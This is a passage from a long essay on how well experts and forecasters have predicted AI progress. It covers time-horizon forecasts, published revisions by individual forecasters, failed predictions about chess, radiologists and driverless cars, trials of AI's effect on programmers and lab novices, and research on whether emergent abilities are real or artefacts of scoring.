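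A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If four such systems took the test, at least one would do that well about 18% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation, and the result already counts against the median forecast for 2026.

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about time horizons. METR defines a system's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added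 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours by the end of 2030 requires only one every 39 months. So if the medians reflect anyone's real view, the experts expected the recent pace to last through 2026 and then slow to less than a fifth of it. They may have had a reason, such as an expected shortage of computation. It is at least as likely that many answered each question separately, by what sounded reasonable, and never compared the two. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the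 same horizon, which implies a much milder slowdown, although in the 2022 tournament they had expected less progress in AI than the experts did.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median forecast date was 2050. Together these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

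This definition should be easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' because it leaves out physical work, yet the panel's date is later than the researchers' 2042. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI scientists, and it had to predict when a majority would agree. Still, the order of the dates is another reason to read expert forecasts alongside the questions the experts were asked.

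Because the panel keeps its members, it can measure how individuals change. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters used a ten-point scale to rate how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. After nine months of rapid AI progress, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answer by one level or less, while about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

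### Forecasters who published their revisions

A few people publish their probabilities with explanations, and publish new ones when they change their minds. Unlike a survey, these records show which evidence led to each change.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. She pointed out that people are usually believed to make the opposite errors, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating usefulness.

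On 14 January 2026 she made new forecasts for the end of that year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon at 50% success, just under five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because the trend might have become steeper, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

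Within weeks she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. She didn't trust the exact figure, which had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and gave more weight to the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, which fell in a range she had given well under a 20% chance in January. METR may never be able to score this guess, because its tasks are too short to measure such a horizon.

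Her views on more extreme outcomes changed less. In January she had put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research, has revised his forecasts both earlier and later. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all of AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. He had thought it plausible that much larger training runs would bring horizons of eight hours by then. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than before but not the leap he had considered possible.

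By March 2026 he had nearly doubled the lower figure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his probability for the end of 2028 as a bit below 30%, or perhaps 26% on the strict definition he had used before. That was almost the same as his original estimate fourteen months earlier. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, but he raised his estimate mainly because of a specific error that he could measure.

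He had expected AI systems to manage tasks about four times longer than METR's figures suggested if the results were easy to check. The ratio now seemed to be about 20, and possibly well over 100. On such tasks, a system can recover from its mistakes by writing its own tests and revising its solution when they fail. In his own trials, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects. They made far less progress on a research problem that needed good ideas, and he still thought their taste was poor. He therefore became much more confident about AI's ability to do easily checked work, but only moderately more confident about its ability to automate research.

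He also warned that his numbers were unstable, and said that in the week before publishing he had shifted towards later dates just by thinking more about the question.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They mostly moved their dates later after the scenario appeared in 2025, but in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

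Kokotajlo and Lifland use an explicit model, so we can see which inputs changed. Both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time because of new measurements from METR, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon at 80% success that he thought an AI system would need before it could replace the engineers, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. This is only a rough calculation, since their model doesn't assume steady doubling, but it shows how expert intuition can be an input to a quantitative forecast.

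The AI Futures Project also treats other people's intuition as evidence. It gives a little weight to the views of some researchers it respects at AI companies, who expect automated AI research even sooner than it does. Its reason is that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. This reasoning is sound as long as the researchers would be less likely to expect automation if it weren't coming. But people who work on a technology may be hopeful about it either way, as the hydrogen and carbon-capture experts were.

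Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland were all surprised in early 2026, but their surprises were not independent. All four were reacting to Claude Opus 4.6, relied on METR's measurements and read one another's work. If METR's estimate for that model was too high, their revisions share the error.

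## Where experts expected too much

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon announced the forecast on 14 November at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh, in a talk he had prepared with Newell. They published the talk the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

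The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the talk's four predictions. Within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Finally, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The full wording, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, also includes "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

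Simon and Newell knew the field as well as anyone. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems. Other researchers' programs played decent checkers, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. Until then, computers had mostly handled problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Simon thought the new programs showed how people deal with vaguer problems, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. He expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people can "in a visible future", though he admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

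Only the chess prediction is easy to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so Simon and Newell were about thirty years too early. If they were 90% sure it would happen within ten years, their miss carried 3.3 bits of surprise. The music prediction is much looser. Simon already knew a "competent judge" who found the computer's counterpoint aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could have counted the prediction as true when he made it.

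A year after Kasparov's defeat, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for a citation for his chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He didn't explain why he counted the chess prediction as a success when its date was off by thirty years.

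Some readers had scoffed from the start. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, printed in the same journal, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke works because a prediction that something will happen can always come true later if nobody holds the forecaster to the date, while a prediction that it never will can be proved wrong at any time.

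In 2014, Rémi Coulom also predicted ten years, for Go, and AlphaGo took less than two. He and Simon had both written programs of the kind they were forecasting about, yet Simon's forecast was too early and Coulom's was too late. Two cases can't establish much, but both men may have used a round number to mean little more than "not yet, though I expect to see it".

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that "it might be ten years", according to the fuller quotation in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, but most retellings leave this out.

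Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Hinton made the remark with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the researchers on stage with him objected. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who seven years later told the US Senate how much the progress of language models had surprised him. The two researchers may not have agreed with Hinton, but the specialists in the room in 2016 apparently found nothing absurd in a claim that turned out to be badly wrong.

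Even Hinton's ten-year deadline has now passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since 2016, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton spoke (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

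These figures are about jobs, and none of them compares a machine with a radiologist on the same scans. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That account is generous to him, because in 2016 he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. Still, his claim about accuracy may have been roughly right, even though his career advice was bad. Radiologists in the US train for five or six years after medical school. If students had followed his advice in 2016, hospitals would have started running short of new radiologists in the early 2020s, during a period when caseloads were growing, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

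In a June 2026 interview, Hinton attributed his mistake to overlooking the demand for scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against AI regulation, quotes the interview at length. If AI lets radiologists read scans twice as fast, and cheaper scans lead doctors to order twice as many, a hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Demand also grew for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population.

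He also had the wrong picture of a radiologist's job, which he based on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans alone. But many radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients or carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software takes over part of such a job, the doctor spends more time on the rest.

That second explanation is popular but may not explain much. In November 2026 the journal NEJM AI published a study of about $45 billion in payments by Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that 96% of the money paid for diagnostic radiology went to services with no physical component. Hands-on work therefore protects few diagnostic radiologists. The researchers didn't test whether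 software could safely provide those services, some of which involve judgement about ambiguous cases.

Payment rules may matter more. Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, and Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and nobody has settled who is liable when a machine misses a tumour. Hospitals would still need a doctor to sign off on scans even if a system outperformed every radiologist. Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026). He has given no new date, so nobody will be able to score the revised forecast.

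Hinton's forecast wasn't about imaging technicians, who operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, but writers sometimes cite a shortage of them as evidence against him. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a gap of 600 technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. That gap does fit Hinton's admission that hospitals are doing more scans.

### Driverless cars

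The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about driverless cars, all with target dates, that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen of those dates had passed by the end of 2025. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the twenty predictions had come true.

All the executives were betting on the same technology and could read one another's announcements, so the list is closer to one large mistake than to eighteen independent ones. They also had investors to please, so the dates they gave in public may not have been their honest median estimates.

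Some short-term forecasts were also too high. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company's taxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double the fleet to 60.

Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on what "driverless" means. In 2017 it meant that a car drove itself to its destination without further human help. In 2025 Waymo carried paying passengers in five US metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat, and it planned to reach ten in 2026. But remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, which people in the field believe happens every few miles. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and rows of waiting cars blocked junctions.

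In a later post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks adds that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was still running a much smaller service that was barely open to the public. Tesla's taxis still had a human in the car or in a chase car. General Motors had closed its service, Cruise, in 2024. So passengers can take driverless taxis in Phoenix, several years later than the executives promised, but not in most American cities.

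### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks made his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most give a year before which something will not happen ("no earlier than"), some give a year by which it will ("by"), and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist, but at the start of 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

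Several of his predictions do look good. He wrote that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, and Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove him wrong. He also wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Enthusiasts called this far too gloomy, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people wash and get out of bed, and nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks.

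He admits that some of his predictions were too optimistic. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused. He also expected that by 2025 a conversational program would keep track of long-term context, which he thinks language models still can't do. However, he underestimated how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total flights rose from 46 when he wrote to 582 eight years later.

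He has judged himself more leniently on Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He didn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote humans help the cars and Waymo often chooses where to stop. In 2026 he relaxed his definition to allow remote helpers, but only for his 50-city prediction, which held under either definition. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining objection would be that the car sometimes stops down the street, and most passengers would still say he was wrong by seven or eight years.

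He also graded himself generously on language models. He had forecast that "the next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a hit. But in his own scorecard he describes them as built on the same kind of many-layered networks as deep learning, so they are hardly beyond it. At the beginning of 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he still thought the next big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

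The form of his predictions also makes his record look better. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2070 or never. It can fail only if the forecaster was too pessimistic, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record today. In 2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, which he marked as correct, and the seventh was the one about suborbital flights by 2026. His scorecard is good evidence that the executives' dates were too early and that he understood how slowly machines enter the physical world, but weak evidence that he knew when anything would happen.

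### Programmers who thought they were faster

Hinton, Simon and the car executives made their predictions in public, where bold claims attract attention. A trial by METR tested the estimates programmers made about their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large, widely used open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

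They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after adjusting for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. A negative S means that AI saved time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, gave them the details of the study, and paid them more the closer they came. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

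| Source of the figure | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The people furthest from the work expected the most from the AI tools. Every group expected AI to speed up the work, when it actually slowed it down, and the programmers still thought it had helped after months of using it on their own projects. They were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The times they predicted for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI.

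Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects too well to need much help. The projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code, and much of what contributors must know isn't written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. Their optimism probably made matters worse, because people keep using a tool they believe is saving them time.

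Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval ranged from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. Becker and colleagues also warned against extending the result to beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code. But the experts knew most of these details when they made their forecasts, which were still off by more than fifty percentage points.

The slowdown may not have lasted. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust either figure, because the experiment was probably losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't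 want to do without it, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Less careful measurements give higher numbers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. The 38% cut in time that the machine learning experts forecast would make a programmer about 1.6 times as fast. If Kwa is even roughly right, that forecast was far too high for experienced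 open-source programmers in early 2025 and may have been too low for Anthropic's researchers a year later. The two figures measure different things in different places, so they don't show that the experts were right, but the experts seem to have been wrong more about timing than about what the tools could ever do.

### Two forecasts in biology

Forecasters made opposite errors when they predicted what language models would do in biology. In the study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent said after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's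 o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, which made the median forecast at least five years too late.

The other forecast was about how much language models would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The forecasts cited here are medians from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

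| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Access to language models made no statistically significant difference to the novices' success.

The percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77. These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they do rule out the median forecaster's prediction. If the true rate were 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. If it were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, that would happen about once in 280 trials.

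The table suggests that the virologists erred because they underestimated how hard their work is for beginners, perhaps because it had long since stopped being hard for them, and not because they had unusually high expectations of AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the true share, and expected language models to add ten percentage points. The superforecasters expected the models to add eight points, doubling the success rate, so the two groups held similar views of how much AI would help.

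The differences between the groups are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's and found a gap that chance would produce about 6.5% of the time. The ranking of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of their resampled datasets, which is only suggestive.

After the results showed that they had expected too much, the forecasters cut their predictions sharply. Their median was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030, so they now expect very little improvement from five years of better models. A repeat of the trial would show whether they corrected too far.

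### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write, was published in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might progress to systems that do AI research better than people. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development expected two years after publication would take about three.

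The project graded its own forecast, and a single pooled percentage obscures considerable variation between measures. A scenario also describes one path without giving its probability, so nobody can work out how surprised its authors should have been. Still, few groups publish a number showing that their best-known work predicted faster progress than occurred. An error of that size is also small compared with Simon's. He expected something to take ten years that took forty, so chess programming advanced at a quarter of the pace he had predicted.

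### Do experts underrate tests and overrate practical effect?

The two biology forecasts suggest a possible rule: experts underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it in practice. The Hypermind forecasters' miss on MATH fits this rule, as do the cases of the radiologists, the driverless cars and METR's programmers. If the rule held, anyone could correct an expert's forecast by checking whether it was about a test or about practical use.

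Experts' tendency to expect too much of AI in practical use and too little on benchmarks has clear exceptions on both sides. Revenue is a practical measure, yet forecasters in the AI Digest survey put the revenue of three leading AI companies at about half its true level. On benchmarks, forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest expected slightly too much progress on a test of recognizing deliberately altered images. Chess is also closer to a benchmark than to a job, because it has fixed rules and a clear result, and Simon and Newell's prediction about it was thirty years too early.

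METR's trial offers one explanation for the revenue. Its programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time when they had actually taken 19% longer, and people pay for what they believe is helping. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is worth money even if the job takes longer. This can't explain all of the revenue, since by 2026 many customers were probably getting real savings, but it shows how forecasters could underestimate a company's sales while overestimating the measured benefit to its customers.

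The pattern may come partly from what the forecasters were asked. Benchmark questions are usually about the best system in the world, so one AI laboratory can raise the result by itself. The laboratory trial and METR's experiment measured how ordinary users did on average, including those who misread the output or took the wrong suggestion. Replacing a profession requires still more, such as a change in what Medicare will pay for. A forecaster who understood the models perfectly could therefore guess too low on benchmarks and too high on users' results and the replacement of professions.

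These cases are also not a representative sample. Hinton's remark is famous because it turned out wrong, and nobody has compiled the practical forecasts by AI researchers that came out right. The Metaculus tournament of 2019 to 2023 came closest to a fair sample, but its results on economic measures were too uncertain to show whether experts generally expect too much.

So the rule holds only in a narrower form. Experts have been too early when they inferred from a system's skill at one task that the people who do that task for a living would disappear, or that an average user would succeed at a whole job. They haven't consistently overestimated how much people would buy. This matters for the Moorean reply because the claim that researchers most often dismiss as absurd, that AI will soon do most human work, is about whole jobs. The record on MATH gives little reason to trust their disbelief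 about the next test score, but someone who rejected Hinton's 2016 prediction about a whole job would have been right, although the specialists on stage with him showed no disbelief.

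## Whether capabilities jump or only seem to

People use the word "jump" for at least four different events in AI progress. A system may suddenly gain an ability that its predecessors lacked. A single metric may rise steeply while the underlying ability grows steadily. Developers may apply a new method or new tools to an existing model. Or the public may suddenly notice an ability, as it did with GPT-3 in July 2020, two months after OpenAI had published the model's scores. When the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, it looked as if AI systems had suddenly learned mathematics, but how much such a surprise counts against expert judgement depends on which of these events happened, because some are much easier to foresee than others.

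### Emergent abilities

GPT-3's loss fell smoothly as the model grew, but its ability to add did not improve as steadily. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than on average for a season. Addition, like the pronouns in Gwern's calculation, makes up too little of the text to affect the average loss much.

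*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing until the model reaches some size, then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

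GPT-3's developers misdiagnosed one of its failures. Given a single worked example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But a larger model of the same general kind was enough: Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

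### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem needs L correct steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, then

P(whole problem correct) = p^L

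For a problem with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 problems that each take ten correct steps, a model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70% will probably go from solving none to solving about three. A similar rise from 80% to 99% adds about 80 points to its score. Anyone who sees only the final scores will think the model barely improved for a long time and then improved suddenly.

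Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance. Earlier tests had been too short to distinguish a very low score from zero.

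Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the output matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they applied the Brier score to the model's probabilities instead.

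They also deliberately produced an apparent jump. They trained small networks to compress images and rebuild them, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, claimed in a heading in its coverage of the paper that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". That goes well beyond the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities, and they could not query several of the models that other researchers had claimed have them.

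The addition example also shows that much of the rise may remain under a metric that gives partial credit. If every answer had three digits and the digits were independent, a score of 8% would require about 43% accuracy per digit, and a score of 80% would require about 93%. Accuracy per digit would still have risen by 50 points from a thirteenfold increase in model size. The all-or-nothing scoring mostly explains why the smaller models seemed to make no progress.

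### Why the whole task still counts

Someone who asks a model to add up an invoice cannot use a total with only three of its four digits right. The metrics that show jumps are often the ones closest to what users need, so a jump in one can be a real jump in usefulness even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

A smooth metric also helps forecasters only if they can use it to predict the score they care about. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. This was a sign of progress, but it didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

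Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the arithmetic around and asked how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required chance of completing a whole task, s, is 50%, a model that gets 90% of steps right can complete tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% nearly 700. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

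The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple, repetitive task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

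Part of the reason was that the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of previous turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In a related test that required many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered without reasoning first, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. So a change in how models answer can lengthen the tasks they complete far more than a forecaster would expect by extrapolating from their old accuracy per step.

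### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Switching to a continuous metric does not always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and measured the probability they gave to the correct option on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. By that measure, and by the Brier score, performance still began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

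Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at what changes inside the network. They used small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

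The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much the network uses each earlier fragment of text when it predicts the next one. Parts of the network that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the fragments needed to copy the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 such parts from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the network from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the need to learn these patterns had delayed it.

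Copies of the same model could learn the task early, late or never, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models learned it sooner on average, and all ten copies learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how this kind of luck can produce a jump on a graph. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden leap whenever the next model happened to succeed.

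Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored almost zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around or above the guessing level.

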